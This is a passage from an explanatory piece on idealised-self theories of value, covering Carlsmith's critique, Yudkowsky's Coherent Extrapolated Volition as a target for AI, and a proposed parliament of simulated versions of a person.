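Asking which method Clare would choose if she were ideal is circular, because we would first need a method for making her ideal. An adviser's approval of the method that produced it isn't enough, since the egoist will probably be glad to have read the novel. Adding more checking doesn't help either. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think for longer and catch mistakes the ten had missed. Carlsmith compares this to a contest to name the largest number, since neither has a best choice.

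He concludes that ideal selves are only possible advisers, and that each person has to decide how far to follow any of them, partly creating their values as they do. Like the commitments that Chang describes, such a decision could settle the matter for Clare, but her starting preferences don't determine what she decides. Two women who begin exactly like her could follow different advisers and lead very different lives. Unless someone specifies the method, "Clare's ideal self" could refer to an adviser who wants her in the monastery or to one who wants her in the city.

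This difficulty arises because people's beliefs, habits and desires are tangled together, so changing some tends to change the others. Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in a separate part of its program. Its designers could make it much better informed without changing that goal.

### Using the idea to instruct a machine

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposed a similar idealisation as a target for a superintelligent AI. Roughly, the AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on it where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so helping him means giving him box B.

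Yudkowsky expected harder cases. He used *spread* for an extrapolation that could come out in several ways, as Clare's could, *muddle* for one that contradicts itself, and *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Where the extrapolations diverge, he wanted the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide.

He also thought that it should be easier for our distant ideal selves to forbid things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying existing cheesecake. If the results are too chaotic, an early version of the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Under this policy, Carlsmith's galaxy-sized adviser could perhaps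 protect its machines, but it couldn't insist on building them everywhere. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* limits the AI to what most existing people would predictably agree on wanting after extrapolation, such as not being turned into paperclips.

In a co-written article, crazy88 points out that Yudkowsky's proposal has an easier task than the philosophical theories. It only has to help an AI find out accurately enough what is good for a person, not define it. One way to do this, inspired by Nick Bostrom's work, is a parliament of simulated versions of the person. They start from different ages, develop along different paths, and then vote and trade with one another. No version has to live two lives, so none needs its memory erased.

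But no member has experienced all the lives it is voting on, and someone has to decide which versions of the person become members. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, for example, choosing members at random could give the mad versions a majority. Even sane members could tie. If the four advisers in Clare's table formed a parliament, they would split two against two, and the choice of a fifth member would decide where she should live.
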